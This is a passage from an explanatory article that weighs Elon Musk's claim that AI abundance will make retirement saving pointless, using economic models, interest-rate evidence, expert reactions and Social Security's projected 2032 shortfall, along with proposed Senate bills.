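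A boom would make these differences much larger in dollars. If the seven companies became ten times as valuable and nothing else changed, a saver with $38,000 in an S&P 500 fund would gain about $114,000, enough to cover about two years of spending for an average older household. A saver with $1 million would gain $3 million, and someone with no account would gain nothing.

Ordinary savers also miss some of the growth because companies stay private while they are young and growing fastest, and 401(k) savers usually can't buy private companies. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent, according to Trammell and Patel. Their example was xAI, Musk's AI company, which has since become part of SpaceX. Anyone can now buy SpaceX shares, but the price already reflects the company's growth before it went public in June 2026. Index funds own some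 private AI firms indirectly, such as OpenAI through Microsoft's stake.

Sanders's bill would affect these accounts too. If a half share is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth $14 trillion in total, and they probably include some of the seven giants in the S&P 500. If the government took half of all seven, an S&P 500 fund would lose about 17 per cent of its value. The saver with $38,000 would lose about $6,300 but get $1,000 a year, and so would come out ahead within seven years. The saver with $1 million would lose $167,000 for the same $1,000 a year. The bill would therefore move AI wealth from people with large retirement accounts to those with small ones or none, which is roughly what Sanders intends.

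### If AI shares fall

Holding a third of a fund in seven companies is risky even if their technology works. If those companies' shares halved and the rest held steady, the fund would lose about 17 per cent. In a real crash, the rest would probably fall too. Investors in the late 1990s were right that the internet would transform the economy, but the Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, lost nearly 80 per cent of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. It did not regain its peak until 2015.

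Musk's gift to children has already shown the risk on a small scale. *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that SpaceX shares had fallen by about 13 per cent in just over five weeks by the time he doubled the gift, amid a wider sell-off in shares linked to AI. The first share pledged to each child had lost almost $20 before any child received it.

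AI shares could fall because the technology disappoints, in which case most workers would at least keep their jobs. They could also fall if the technology succeeds and many companies can build good AI, because competition will then pass most of the benefit to customers, and shareholders won't get the large profits they paid for. Trammell and Patel also think share prices could drop even while the dividends from an index fund rise, which would matter less to people living on the dividends than to people who have to sell.

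A 30-year-old with a job and shares has some protection either way, because wages will probably hold up if AI fails and the shares may do well if AI eliminates the job. A retiree who lives on sales of index funds has no wages to fall back on if the shares do badly.

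## Whether expecting abundance is a reason to save less

Retirees have to live on what they already own, but people with decades of work ahead can still decide how much to save. Musk's last premise is that savings will add nothing to anyone's life once abundance arrives. He concludes that saving now is pointless, and standard economics partly supports him.

### What Musk gets right

An extra $1,000 matters much more to someone living on $20,000 a year than to someone living on $200,000. People therefore gain by moving money from their rich years to their poor ones, which economists call consumption smoothing. Most workers save because they expect to be poorer after they stop working, while medical students borrow because they expect to be richer later.

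Suppose a woman earns $50,000 a year for 20 years and is certain that a universal high income will then pay her $150,000 a year for another 20. If there is no interest, she could spend evenly over the 40 years by spending $100,000 a year, which means borrowing $50,000 a year until the payments start. No bank will lend against Musk's forecast, so the best she can do is follow his advice and spend everything she earns.

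It is correct because she is certain of the money and it comes to her personally. The example also leaves out interest rates, which very fast growth would probably change a great deal.

### Interest rates when everyone expects to be rich

One person who expects to be rich can borrow from people who don't. If everybody expects it, they all want to borrow and nobody wants to lend, so the interest rate rises until enough people are willing to save again. A formula known as the Ramsey rule gives the rate at which that happens:

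*r = ρ + γg*

Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation, and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person. Impatience, *ρ*, is how much more people value spending now than a year from now, and *γ* measures how much they dislike uneven consumption. When people's spending doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if *γ* is 1 and a quarter as much if *γ* is 2.

With *ρ* at 1 per cent and *γ* at 1, growth of 2 per cent a year implies an interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 10 per cent implies 11 per cent. Over 20 years, $10,000 would grow to about $18,100 at 3 per cent and $80,600 at 11 per cent. Faster growth tempts people to spend now, but it also raises the return on saving. For someone whose income grows as fast as everyone else's, the two effects roughly cancel out, so the boom is no reason to change how much they save.

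People whose pay doesn't keep up should save more. In a model with only two periods, now and 20 years from now, a worker who earns $60,000 in both should, with the same *ρ* and *γ*, save about 15 per cent of her present income when the rate is 3 per cent and 38 per cent when it is 11 per cent. She should save more at the higher rate because each dollar saved will buy eight dollars' worth of goods later.

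Higher returns reduce the amount people must put aside to reach a fixed sum. To have $100,000 in 20 years, a saver must put aside about $55,400 now at an annual return of 3 per cent, but only $12,400 at 11 per cent. Someone who wants a plain retirement, and doesn't mind that others have become far richer, could therefore save much less. But that saver would still rely on the account, and would need to have the money in it before the high returns came.

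The return also depends on what the account holds. If real interest rates jumped from 3 to 11 per cent, a newly bought 20-year inflation-linked bond would lose nearly two-thirds of its market value. Shares could rise or fall, since companies would earn more but investors would discount those future earnings more heavily.

### What long-term interest rates imply

If investors believed Musk, long-term interest rates should be very high. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) propose using real interest rates to forecast when AI will transform the economy. With growth of 30 per cent a year, their version of the calculation above gives a real rate of 31 per cent, which would be unprecedented. Fear of extinction would also raise rates, because people have less reason to save if they don't expect to live to spend the money.

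In data from inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, real interest rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth. High ten-year rates also tended to come before a decade of faster growth, but that pattern comes from a few rich countries and overlapping decades, so there are fewer independent observations than the number of data points suggests.

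Chow and colleagues also describe cases in which fast growth would not raise rates:

- **Uncertainty.** If people expect growth of 10 per cent but think it could easily be far lower, they save in case it is. With *γ* at 1 and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, this takes 2 points off the interest rate.
- **Status.** If people care only about having more than their neighbours, a boom that lifts everyone equally leaves them as keen on extra money as before.
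- **New goods.** Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, objects that growth "is not really one thing". People who already have enough food may still want much more money if somebody invents a treatment that adds ten healthy years.

The last two cases are awkward for Musk as well, because savings would then stay valuable even in a very rich society.

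When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made their argument online in 2023, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly underestimating it. Rates have risen a lot since the beginning of this decade. The 30-year real rate on US government debt hit a low of −0.44 per cent in November 2021, according to the data site Multpl. In August 2026 the Treasury sold 30-year inflation-protected bonds at 2.973 per cent, the highest rate in nearly 25 years (Enna, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). The ten-year real rate was 2.91 per cent on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

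These rates are high by recent standards but far below what abundance would imply. With *ρ* at 1 per cent and *γ* at 1, a real rate of 2.9 per cent corresponds to growth of 1.9 per cent a year, about what Americans have had for a century.

The rates also give some indication of how likely investors think a sudden end to scarcity is. A lender who thinks that money may become useless wants extra interest for that risk. An even chance of this happening within 20 years is a risk of about 3.4 per cent a year, which would raise a 20-year real rate from 3 per cent to about 6.5. Investors as a group therefore seem to think Musk's future is much less likely than that. They could be wrong, and the formula is crude. Applied to the negative rates of 2021, it would have implied that investors expected living standards to shrink for 30 years, but central banks' bond purchases were a more likely cause of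 those rates.

### Why rates rose

Analysts disagree about how much of the 2026 rise in ten-year interest rates is due to AI. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed that most of the increase since February was in real rates, so fear of inflation doesn't explain it. Jacob Manoukian, a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank, suggested that investors may be anticipating higher productivity from AI (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). His explanation is the closest to Musk's view, though he was talking about a better productivity cycle, not the end of money.

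Others attribute the rise in bond yields to borrowing. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that large technology companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, against $108 billion in all of 2025, and that the US government was on course for a deficit of about 6 per cent of GDP. When more borrowers compete for the same savings, they have to pay higher interest rates, whether or not anyone expects abundance.

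The economist Robin Brooks blames the government's share of that borrowing. In August he based this on national saving and investment data (Brooks, 2026, *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*). He found more support in November, when AI shares fell sharply after the midterm elections because investors feared tighter rules on data centres. He reasons that if AI had been pushing up long-term rates, they should have fallen too (Brooks, 2026, *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*). Two-year and ten-year rates did fall that week, but the rate investors could lock in for the ten years starting in 2036 did not.

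Those are also the ten years in which Musk expects savings to stop mattering. But one week is a weak test of his forecast, since someone could expect stricter permits for data centres in 2027 and still expect robots everywhere by 2040. A scare in October also had a different effect, with the ten-year rate falling by 0.09 percentage points in a day despite two bad inflation reports. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributed the fall to worries about AI and growth.

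A more systematic study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), tracked US government bond rates around 15 releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term rates fell by more than 0.12 percentage points and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. If the releases had led investors to expect abundance, rates should have risen.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that the releases made investors expect slower growth, or a lower chance of either extinction or the end of scarcity. Expecting extinction and expecting the end of scarcity affect bond prices the same way, because savings would be useless in either case. Other news may have affected rates around the same dates, and the models of 2024 could do far less than those of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence of how investors would react to a working household robot.

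Savers benefit from higher rates, whatever the cause. At the August rate, $10,000 saved for 30 years would buy about $24,100 worth of goods, before tax, compared with about $8,800 at the November 2021 rate. Musk is telling people to stop saving when safe saving pays better than it has for most of this century.

### Saving to own a share of the machines

Expecting transformative AI could also make people save far more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which, at an unknown date, AI will take over all human work and growth will jump to 30 per cent a year. From then on, the wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI, and each household's share of control depends on its wealth when the change happens.

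A parameter, *λ*, sets how much a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. If *λ* is 0, every household gets an equal share. If *λ* is 1, a household that is 10 per cent richer than another gets 10 per cent more, and if *λ* is 2, it gets 21 per cent more.

With equal shares, people expect to be rich and so save less, as Musk recommends. For the first 5 to 12 years, they run down what the economy already has. When shares are instead proportional to wealth, people start by saving around 80 per cent of output. One-year interest rates are then about 10 to 16 per cent, depending on which forecast of AI's arrival the model uses, compared with about 3 per cent under equal shares.

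Both cases use the same AI forecast, so whether people should spend more than they earn or save four-fifths of their income depends entirely on how society distributes the machines.

This saving is partly self-defeating because households in the model start with equal wealth and all save more, so none gets ahead of the others and all consume less in the meantime. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for them and all end up worse off. A single household that followed Musk's advice while the rest kept saving would do worst, since it would have almost no share of the AI when wages stopped.

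Maresca calls the savings rates extreme and expects that real households would respond much less. Actual interest rates of about 3 per cent suggest that few people are competing in this way yet. The model also fixes the total amount of AI labour. In reality companies could build more robots, so latecomers might still buy some. In the model, a household's share of AI labour depends only on the productive capital it owns, so someone preparing for this future would want company stock, not cash or government bonds.

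### Saving when abundance is only possible

Nobody can be sure whether abundance will come, so the question is how much a given chance of it should change what a person saves. Suppose a worker has an income in one period and none in the next, and savings earn no interest. With probability *p*, abundance comes, and she has all she wants and her savings are worthless. Otherwise, she has only what she saved. Her satisfaction follows the logarithm of her spending, which corresponds to *γ* = 1.

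If she saves a share *s* of her income, the part of her expected satisfaction that she can affect is

*ln(1 − s) + (1 − p) ln(s)*

She should save until another dollar would do as much good in either period. That happens when 1/(1 − *s*) equals (1 − *p*)/*s*, which gives

*s = (1 − p) / (2 − p)*

A more cautious worker, with *γ* at 3, suffers more from a very poor old age and should save more at any given chance of abundance:

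| Chance of abundance | Share of income saved (*γ* = 1) | Share saved by a more cautious worker (*γ* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 41% | 37% | 46% |
| 50% | 33% | 44% |
| 90% | 9% | 32% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The second row of the table applies to a person who thinks each of Musk's four premises is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it. Even this generous view of his argument justifies cutting her saving by only about a quarter, or by less than a tenth if she is cautious, and she would be justified in saving nothing only if she were certain he was right.

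These shares are high because the two periods are equally long and the worker has no public pension. With 45 years of work, 20 of retirement and *γ* at 1, the same calculation gives 31 per cent if abundance is impossible and 18 per cent if it has a 50 per cent chance. Social Security and investment returns would lower both figures.

### When AI threatens the wage

The table assumes that AI can only make the worker richer, but AI could also take away wages she was counting on. Suppose she expects to keep working part-time in the second period for half her present pay. To spend the same amount in each period, she should save 25 per cent of her present pay now, which lets her spend three-quarters of it in each period. If she knows the later wage will vanish, she should save 50 per cent.

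If she has an even chance of half pay or no pay, she should save about 42 per cent. This is more than the midpoint of 37.5 because having too little hurts her more than having too much helps. Economists call the extra amount precautionary saving.

Now suppose AI is equally likely to bring abundance or to eliminate her later job. She should save 33 per cent, compared with 25 per cent without AI, even though there is an even chance that her savings will be useless. She should save less than she would without AI only if the chance of abundance exceeds two-thirds. Musk predicts both abundance and job losses, and a worker who finds the job losses more believable than the payments should probably save more.

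### The price of a ten-year pause

Someone who puts $500 a month into a retirement account for 35 years, at a real return of 5 per cent a year, ends up with about $554,000. Someone who waits ten years for abundance before starting ends up with about $293,000. Skipping $60,000 of contributions leaves the late starter $261,000 poorer. If an employer would have added 50 cents to each dollar, the gap is about $392,000. Without the match, the late starter would have to put in about $946 a month for the remaining 25 years to catch up.

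The financial adviser Ted Jenkin made the same point in a Fox News opinion piece, warning that a 40-year-old who paused saving for ten years could lose "hundreds of thousands of dollars" of retirement income. That is about right for a fairly ordinary saver. On the same assumptions, skipping $500 a month from 40 to 50 costs about $177,000 by age 67, or $265,000 including the lost employer match.

A saver can also regret having saved. If money becomes useless in 2036, someone who saved $500 a month until then will have given up $60,000 of spending for nothing. If it doesn't, someone who waited until then to start saving, and who withdraws 4 per cent of the account each year, will have about $10,500 less to live on in each year of retirement.

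Whether the pause makes sense depends on how likely abundance is. Suppose a worker has $60,000 a year after tax and expects $30,000 a year from Social Security and 20 years of retirement. Pausing lets her spend $60,000 a year instead of $54,000 for ten years. If abundance doesn't arrive, she lives on about $41,700 a year in retirement instead of $52,200. With *γ* at 1 and no impatience, the pause is worth it only if she puts the chance of abundance before she retires above about 76 per cent. That threshold is higher for a more cautious person and somewhat lower for an impatient one.

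### People with little to spare

Some people have good reason to save less than the standard advice recommends, even if Musk is completely wrong. Suppose a care aide has $30,000 a year after tax and expects $20,000 a year from Social Security. If she saved $500 a month for 35 years, she would live on $24,000 a year while raising her children and then on about $42,200 in retirement. To spend about the same amount every year, she would save about $178 a month, which would give her just under $28,000 a year. She would need to save more if her Social Security were cut sharply.

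The sacrifice is also greater for her, because with *γ* at 1, giving up $500 a month hurts about twice as much on $30,000 a year as on $60,000. Fortune (2026) cited a Federal Reserve survey in which fewer than half of people could cover a $2,000 expense from savings. Someone who couldn't, and who puts all her spare money in a retirement account, may have to put a car repair on a credit card at 20 per cent or more, or pay the penalty for early withdrawal. She would usually do better to contribute just enough to get her employer's match, then pay off the card and build up some cash.

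One expert interviewed by RNZ (2026), New Zealand's public broadcaster, saw no downside to preparing for the future: "If it turns out better than you expected, yay." That is nearly true for someone on a good salary, but not for a parent who goes without heating to save for a retirement that may be comfortable anyway. Her present poverty may be a good reason to save less, but it would be one even without AI.

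### What the financial experts said

Retirement specialists rejected Musk's January advice. Business Insider's *Elon Musk said retirement savings 'won't matter' in 20 years* collected reactions from seven experts that month. Geoffrey Sanzenbacher, of Boston College's Center for Retirement Research, said that most Americans "should absolutely ignore these comments" and called the message dangerous. He doubted Musk's timeline and thought the advice came at an especially bad time because Social Security faces a shortfall that will likely lead to cuts.

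The Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn't a Retirement Strategy* (2026) reports that Olivia Mitchell, who studies pensions at the Wharton business school, called the advice risky and potentially damaging. She argues that people should plan for the possibility that optimistic scenarios don't come true. The two-period example supports her argument, since even a 90 per cent chance of abundance leaves some reason to save.

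Allison Schrager, an economist who is hopeful about AI, gave the fullest reply. In *Musk is wrong about AI and retirement* (2026), she considers several possible futures and finds that people would need savings in nearly all of them.

In one scenario, AI resembles railways or electricity, which changed how people lived without an abrupt jump in growth. Shares do well, but probably not well enough to make up for how little Americans save, and retirees still have to pay people to look after them. In another, AI speeds up invention. Schrager points out that a cure for cancer would make people live longer, so they would need more money. At a real return of 3 per cent, someone who spends $40,000 a year from savings needs about $595,000 for a 20-year retirement and $784,000 for a 30-year one.

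Schrager also considers a future in which the data centres don't pay off, the stock market falls for years and the government collects less tax. She says people would then obviously need savings, though money held only in AI shares would be little help.

Schrager thinks Musk would be right only if AI kills everyone, and she says, sensibly, that this possibility shouldn't guide anyone's retirement plan. Her list of futures leaves out the one Musk predicts, where robots do nearly all work, including care, and everyone shares in the output. She considers robot carers but doubts that they can replace human company. She therefore shows that people would need savings in the futures she finds likely, but doesn't show that they would in Musk's. Her best argument is that nobody knows which future is coming, and she describes saving as a hedge against that uncertainty.

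Jenkin says savings also give people choices, such as when to stop working and where to live. An account can pay for a year of retraining if a job disappears, or for a move to a city with more work. People could use the money in these ways in the years before abundance, even if it came on schedule.

Financial advisers have an interest in telling people to keep saving, since many of them charge a percentage of what their clients invest. That interest is weaker for professors such as Mitchell and Sanzenbacher. Neither the advisers nor the professors needed a forecast of AI to reach their view, so a saver can follow their advice without deciding whether Musk is right about robots.

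### Whether believers in transformative AI save less

There is little direct evidence on whether households that expect AI to change everything are already saving less. A few people plainly use the forecast as an excuse, like the X user whose post about her questionable financial decisions prompted Musk's October reply, but a handful of posts can't show whether they would have saved otherwise.

The closest evidence is about fear of catastrophe. Chow and colleagues cite research linking people's saving to their risk of dying. In the 1980s, the economist Joel Slemrod used the Doomsday Clock of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to measure the threat of nuclear war, and found that Americans tended to save less in years when war seemed more likely. That fits the theory, since a person who expects to die in a war has little use for a pension. But the clock moved only a few times a decade,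 and inflation, taxes and the age of the population also affected saving in those years.

A survey about AI would have a similar problem. People who expect transformative AI soon are probably younger and better paid than average, and more likely to work in technology. Their age might explain any unusually small pensions, and their salaries any unusually large investments. The survey would have to compare people of similar age and income, and preferably follow the same people as their views changed.

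A survey would also have to ask what kind of future people expect. Someone who believes in universal high income has a reason to spend, and so does someone who expects extinction. But someone who thinks AI will take her job and enrich its owners has a reason to buy shares. If a survey grouped all three as believers in transformative AI, their choices could cancel out and the average saving rate could look normal.

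Most households may not be acting on a belief in future abundance. Maresca notes that forecasts of transformative AI come from unusually well-informed people, and that many ordinary households probably expect present conditions to continue. Habit also matters, because many employers enrol new workers in a 401(k) automatically, and a worker who agrees with Musk keeps saving until she cancels the contributions.

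## What people without savings would fall back on

Someone who follows Musk's advice not to save would depend mainly on Social Security if the abundance he predicts comes late. For example, a worker who takes home $60,000 a year and expects $30,000 a year from Social Security would see her income halve at retirement if she never saved. If the retirement fund runs out as its trustees project and Congress does nothing, she would get about $23,400, or 39 per cent of her former take-home pay.

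Someone without savings could keep working past 67, but AI might already have made employers less keen to hire them. A homeowner could sell the house or borrow against it. The very poorest retirees can claim Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit that pays a single person with no other income up to $994 a month in 2026. To qualify, a single person may have no more than $2,000 in assets, not counting a home and a car.

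### Where Social Security's money comes from

Workers and employers together pay a tax of 12.4 per cent of wages, of which 10.6 points go to the retirement fund and 1.8 to a separate fund for disabled workers. The retirement fund therefore receives $6,360 a year for a worker who earns $60,000. In 2026, this tax does not apply to wages above $184,500.

In 2025 Social Security's retirement fund took in $1.249 trillion, about 91 per cent of it from the payroll tax, and paid out $1.449 trillion, according to the Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026). The $200 billion difference came out of the fund's reserves, which ended the year at $2.34 trillion. The gap is widening as more people retire, and the trustees expect the reserves to run out in the last quarter of 2032.

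Social Security would continue after its retirement trust fund ran out, because workers would still be paying payroll taxes. But the law allows the fund to pay out only what it has, and the trustees project that incoming money would cover 78 per cent of promised benefits. Everyone's benefits would fall by 22 per cent, including those of people in their nineties. By 2100 the fund could pay only 62 per cent of promised benefits. If Congress let the retirement fund use the disability fund's money, the combined funds would last until 2034 and could then pay 83 per cent.

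Bessent signed this report as managing trustee in June 2026, the month before he endorsed Musk's forecast on television. Its outlook was worse than the previous year's, mainly because the trustees now expect fewer births and fewer immigrants, and so fewer future workers. The 2025 tax law also reduced the fund's revenue from income tax on benefits.

### One retiree's benefit before and after

The average Social Security benefit is $2,071 a month, according to *Durbin, Cassidy, Kaine, Tillis, King, Cornyn, Coons, Armstrong Introduce Bipartisan Proposal* (2026), a press release from Senator Dick Durbin's office for a Social Security bill. A 22 per cent cut would reduce it by $456, to $1,615. Most retirees also pay a premium for Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, out of their benefit. After the standard 2026 premium of $202.90, a retiree with the average benefit would have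 $1,868 a month to live on before the cut and $1,412 after it.

The press also often cites a larger cut of 24 per cent, from *No State Spared* by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for smaller deficits. That cut would average $500 a month, ranging from $459 in Mississippi to $556 in Connecticut. The committee used projections from the trustees' 2025 report and notes that the trustees have since lowered their estimate to about 22 per cent. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes its own forecasts for Congress, expects an average cut of 28 per cent from 2032 to 2036, which would be $580 a month on the average benefit.

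Social Security provides most of the income of more than 40 per cent of older Americans, the Miami Herald reported, citing the committee's figures. Durbin's office warned that the cut could push more than three million additional people into poverty. Supplemental Security Income would offset part of the cut for some of them. General taxes fund it, so depletion of the Social Security trust fund would not affect it, and the first $20 a month of other income does not reduce it. A retiree whose monthly benefit fell from $1,200 to $936 could claim $78, for a total of $1,014, if she owned almost nothing.

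### What households have put aside

A retiree would need about $137,000 in savings to replace the lost $456 a month by withdrawing 4 per cent each year. Many households approaching retirement have less than that. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of family finances, the median balance among families aged 55 to 64 with retirement accounts was $185,000, enough to cover the cut with about $160 a month left over. But roughly four in ten families in that age group had no account, and the median is far lower when they are included.

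Another Federal Reserve survey found that 28 per cent of adults who had not retired had no retirement savings in 2022. Some were students or had just started work, so the share among mid-career adults was lower.

Emergency savings are low as well. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 55 per cent of adults had saved enough to cover three months of expenses, down from 59 per cent in 2021. Three months of savings can support someone between jobs, but would barely help if the abundance Musk predicts came ten years late.

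Many people without savings could not have saved much on their wages, so Musk's advice changes little for them. It most harms people who can afford to save but stop. Pausing contributions for ten years can cost an ordinary saver hundreds of thousands of dollars by retirement, and Social Security may also be paying less by then.

### How AI could help or hurt the pension

Faster growth would help Social Security if it raised wages. The trustees assume that the average wage will rise by 1.72 per cent a year after inflation until 2035. A rough calculation shows how much of the promised benefits incoming money could cover at the end of 2032 if wages grew at other rates for six years:

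| Wage growth per year, after inflation | Share of benefits covered |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 1.7% (trustees' assumption) | 78% |
| 2.7% | 83% |
| 4% | 89% |
| 6% | 100% |

The calculation holds the number of workers steady and leaves out both the somewhat higher benefits new retirees would earn and the extra time the reserves would last if wages grew faster. Even so, one extra percentage point of wage growth would remove less than a quarter of the cut. Removing all of it would take wage growth of about 6 per cent a year, several times faster than American wages have grown in recent decades.

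Growth helps the fund less over the long run, because higher wages also earn workers higher benefits. This year the trustees raised their forecast of wage growth for the next decade from 1.44 to 1.72 per cent a year. According to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026), the change in economic assumptions improved the fund's 75-year balance by 0.10 per cent of taxable wages. The remaining gap is 4.42 per cent.

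Growth still helps the fund somewhat because a person's benefit follows wages only until about the time she retires, and prices after that, as Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) explain in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* Suppose a woman retires on a benefit worth 40 per cent of the average wage. If wages then grow by 2 per cent a year after inflation, her benefit will be worth 27 per cent of the average wage after 20 years. If they grow by 5 per cent, it will be worth 15 per cent. She can buy the same goods in both cases, but a care aide's pay will probably have risen with everyone else's. The fund's savings in a boom come partly from retirees' benefits falling behind wages, and Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would accept this indefinitely.

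AI could also reduce payroll tax revenue, because the tax falls on wages and not on profits. If output tripled but labour's share of it fell to 15 per cent, total wages would fall by a quarter, and the fund could pay less than 60 per cent of promised benefits. The country could easily afford the full amount, since today's benefits would cost less than 2 per cent of the larger GDP, but retirees would face a deep cut unless Congress found the money elsewhere.

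The wage ceiling makes this worse. Social Security loses $9,920 a year if AI eliminates an accountant's $80,000 job, but collects nothing extra if AI doubles an engineer's salary from $300,000 to $600,000. Dynan and colleagues include cases in which all the gains go to the best-paid fifth of the population, and one in which they all go to owners of capital in that group. Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told The Center Square he had seen no sign that Congress was grappling with how AI would affect taxes and spending.

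### Musk's warning of bankruptcy

Congress could cover Social Security's gap out of general taxes or borrowing, but the federal government already owes more than $39 trillion. Fortune reported that in February 2026 Musk repeated to Dwarkesh Patel his warning that the country is "1,000% going to go bankrupt" without AI and robots. He pointed out that interest on the debt costs about $1 trillion a year, more than the military budget.

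Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, tested a milder version of this claim. Their study, which the Brookings Institution published on 1 July, modelled a once-in-a-generation productivity boom. On its own, the boom would cut the annual deficit from roughly 6 per cent of GDP to 2 per cent by 2036. Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, puts the saving at $2.2 trillion. Tax revenue would grow with the economy, and AI could also cut waste in health care, where administration accounts for about a quarter of costs.

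But an AI boom could also have side effects that earlier booms did not:

- Better medicine would keep people alive longer. In a highly disruptive case, there would be 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036, drawing Social Security and Medicare.
- About 6 million fewer people would be working, so the government would collect less tax and pay out more in food and disability benefits.
- More income would go to owners of capital, whom the government generally taxes less heavily than workers.
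- Heavy investment in AI would push up interest rates and add about $60 billion to the cost of the debt by 2036.
- An arms race in AI could add more than $350 billion to defence spending over ten years.

Harris and colleagues estimate that these effects could together cancel more than half of the improvement, leaving $1 trillion or less. The most important factor in their model is the size of the boom, which nobody knows. Musk also expects all work to become optional, which would be a much larger disruption than losing six million workers.

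Dynan and colleagues estimate that if AI raised productivity growth by half a percentage point a year, federal debt would rise from about 101 per cent of GDP now to about 136 per cent in three decades, instead of 175 per cent. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reported that the Budget Lab at Yale found debt would level off relative to the economy if productivity grew strongly without mass unemployment. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reported the lab's later finding that a productivity boom would help much less under current tax policies.

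None of this rules out Musk's much larger boom. If output rose to 11 times its present level and prices stayed the same, today's debt would equal about 9 per cent of GDP. Musk expects prices to fall, which would make a fixed debt harder to repay. If they fell by 55 per cent, the debt would be about 20 per cent of GDP, which would still be easily manageable.

His claim that nothing else would work is much weaker. Congress can raise taxes and cut spending. *Testimony of Marc Goldwein* (Goldwein, 2026), given to the Senate Finance Committee, cites CBO projections that debt will reach 120 per cent of GDP by 2036 if Social Security keeps paying full benefits, but will stabilise at around 112 per cent if it pays out only the revenue it receives. Limiting benefits in this way would be cruel, but it would stabilise the debt without robots. The United States also borrows in its own currency, which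 makes outright default less likely, though it could still suffer high inflation or a sharp rise in interest rates.

### Waiting for growth

The administration is also relying on growth. At the Senate Finance Committee on 3 June 2026, Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, reminded Bessent that 10,000 baby boomers join Social Security every day. He held up a "big spreadsheet" and said that the solutions on offer were inadequate. Lichtenberg reports that Cassidy had shown Bessent similar projections in the secretary's office, and described the line on the screen as "just going down."

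Bessent replied that the country had "a growth problem and a spending problem", and that more people in better-paid jobs would put more money into the trust fund. He has long argued for growth of about 3 per cent a year. When senators pressed him for a more direct fix, he said the administration would "work on anything" except higher taxes or lower benefits for older people. His reasoning about jobs is sound, but the growth he hopes for would not be enough to prevent the cut. Even if it added a percentage point to yearly wage growth, retirees would still lose about 17 per cent of their benefits in 2032.

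Bessent's argument also depends on people continuing to work for wages. If jobs become optional, as Musk predicts, there will be few wages to tax, so Bessent can't rely on both Musk's forecast and the payroll tax for long.

### What senators have proposed

Cassidy and Durbin introduced the PROMISE Act on 14 July. Cassidy had recently lost his primary to a Trump-backed rival, and Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, is retiring. The bill's eight original sponsors were four Republicans, three Democrats and an independent. They did not include Ricketts, Hawley or Boozman, who dismissed Musk's prediction two weeks later.

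The bill would require the bipartisan Social Security Advisory Board to draft a plan that keeps the funds solvent for at least 50 years. The bill itself does not specify whose taxes would rise or whose benefits would fall. Committees in both chambers could amend the plan, but it would go to the floor even if they did nothing. Each chamber would vote after 100 hours of debate, and the plan would need 60 votes in the Senate.

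The Finance Committee discussed such procedures on 5 August, but the sponsors have struggled to find support, according to *How to avoid a Social Security cut?* (Freking, 2026). AARP, the large lobby group for older Americans, opposes the bill because it would fast-track changes and limit amendments. Cassidy complained that colleagues "don't want to take a tough vote", even one that only sets up a process. He and Durbin leave the Senate in January 2027, when the bill will lapse unless Congress has passed it.

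Cassidy has also worked with Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, on a plan to borrow $1.5 trillion and invest it, largely in shares, for 75 years. Meanwhile, the government would borrow a projected $26.6 trillion more to keep paying benefits. Cassidy expects the fund to repay about two-thirds of that, Fortune (2026) reported, so Congress would still have to raise taxes or cut benefits. Goldwein, of the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, cited two analyses in which the returns fell short about 70 per cent of the time, even on the most optimistic assumptions. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College said the idea "does virtually nothing" to solve the problem. The fund would have one advantage if AI moved income from wages to capital, because its shares might gain value as payroll tax revenue fell.

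On 18 November Ron Johnson, the Wisconsin Republican who chairs the Senate Budget Committee, introduced the Stop Scaring Seniors Act. The bill would move money from the general budget into Social Security's retirement fund whenever the fund could not pay full benefits, according to Higham's *Republican who called Social Security 'Ponzi scheme' floats new funding plan* (2026). Retirees would avoid the cut, but the bill provides no new revenue. Goldwein had estimated in August that borrowing to fill the gap would add about $190 trillion to the debt over 75 years, after inflation, or 165 per cent of GDP. The Intelligencer's *Senator’s Social Security legislation could ‘trigger fiscal crisis,’ groups warn* (2026) reported budget groups' warnings that Johnson's bill could set off a fiscal crisis.

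Congress will probably not let the full cut happen. More than 70 million people receive Social Security, and in 1983 Congress passed a rescue law shortly before the money would have run out. But that law raised the retirement age for younger workers, and a new one could also put much of the cost on people who have not yet retired.

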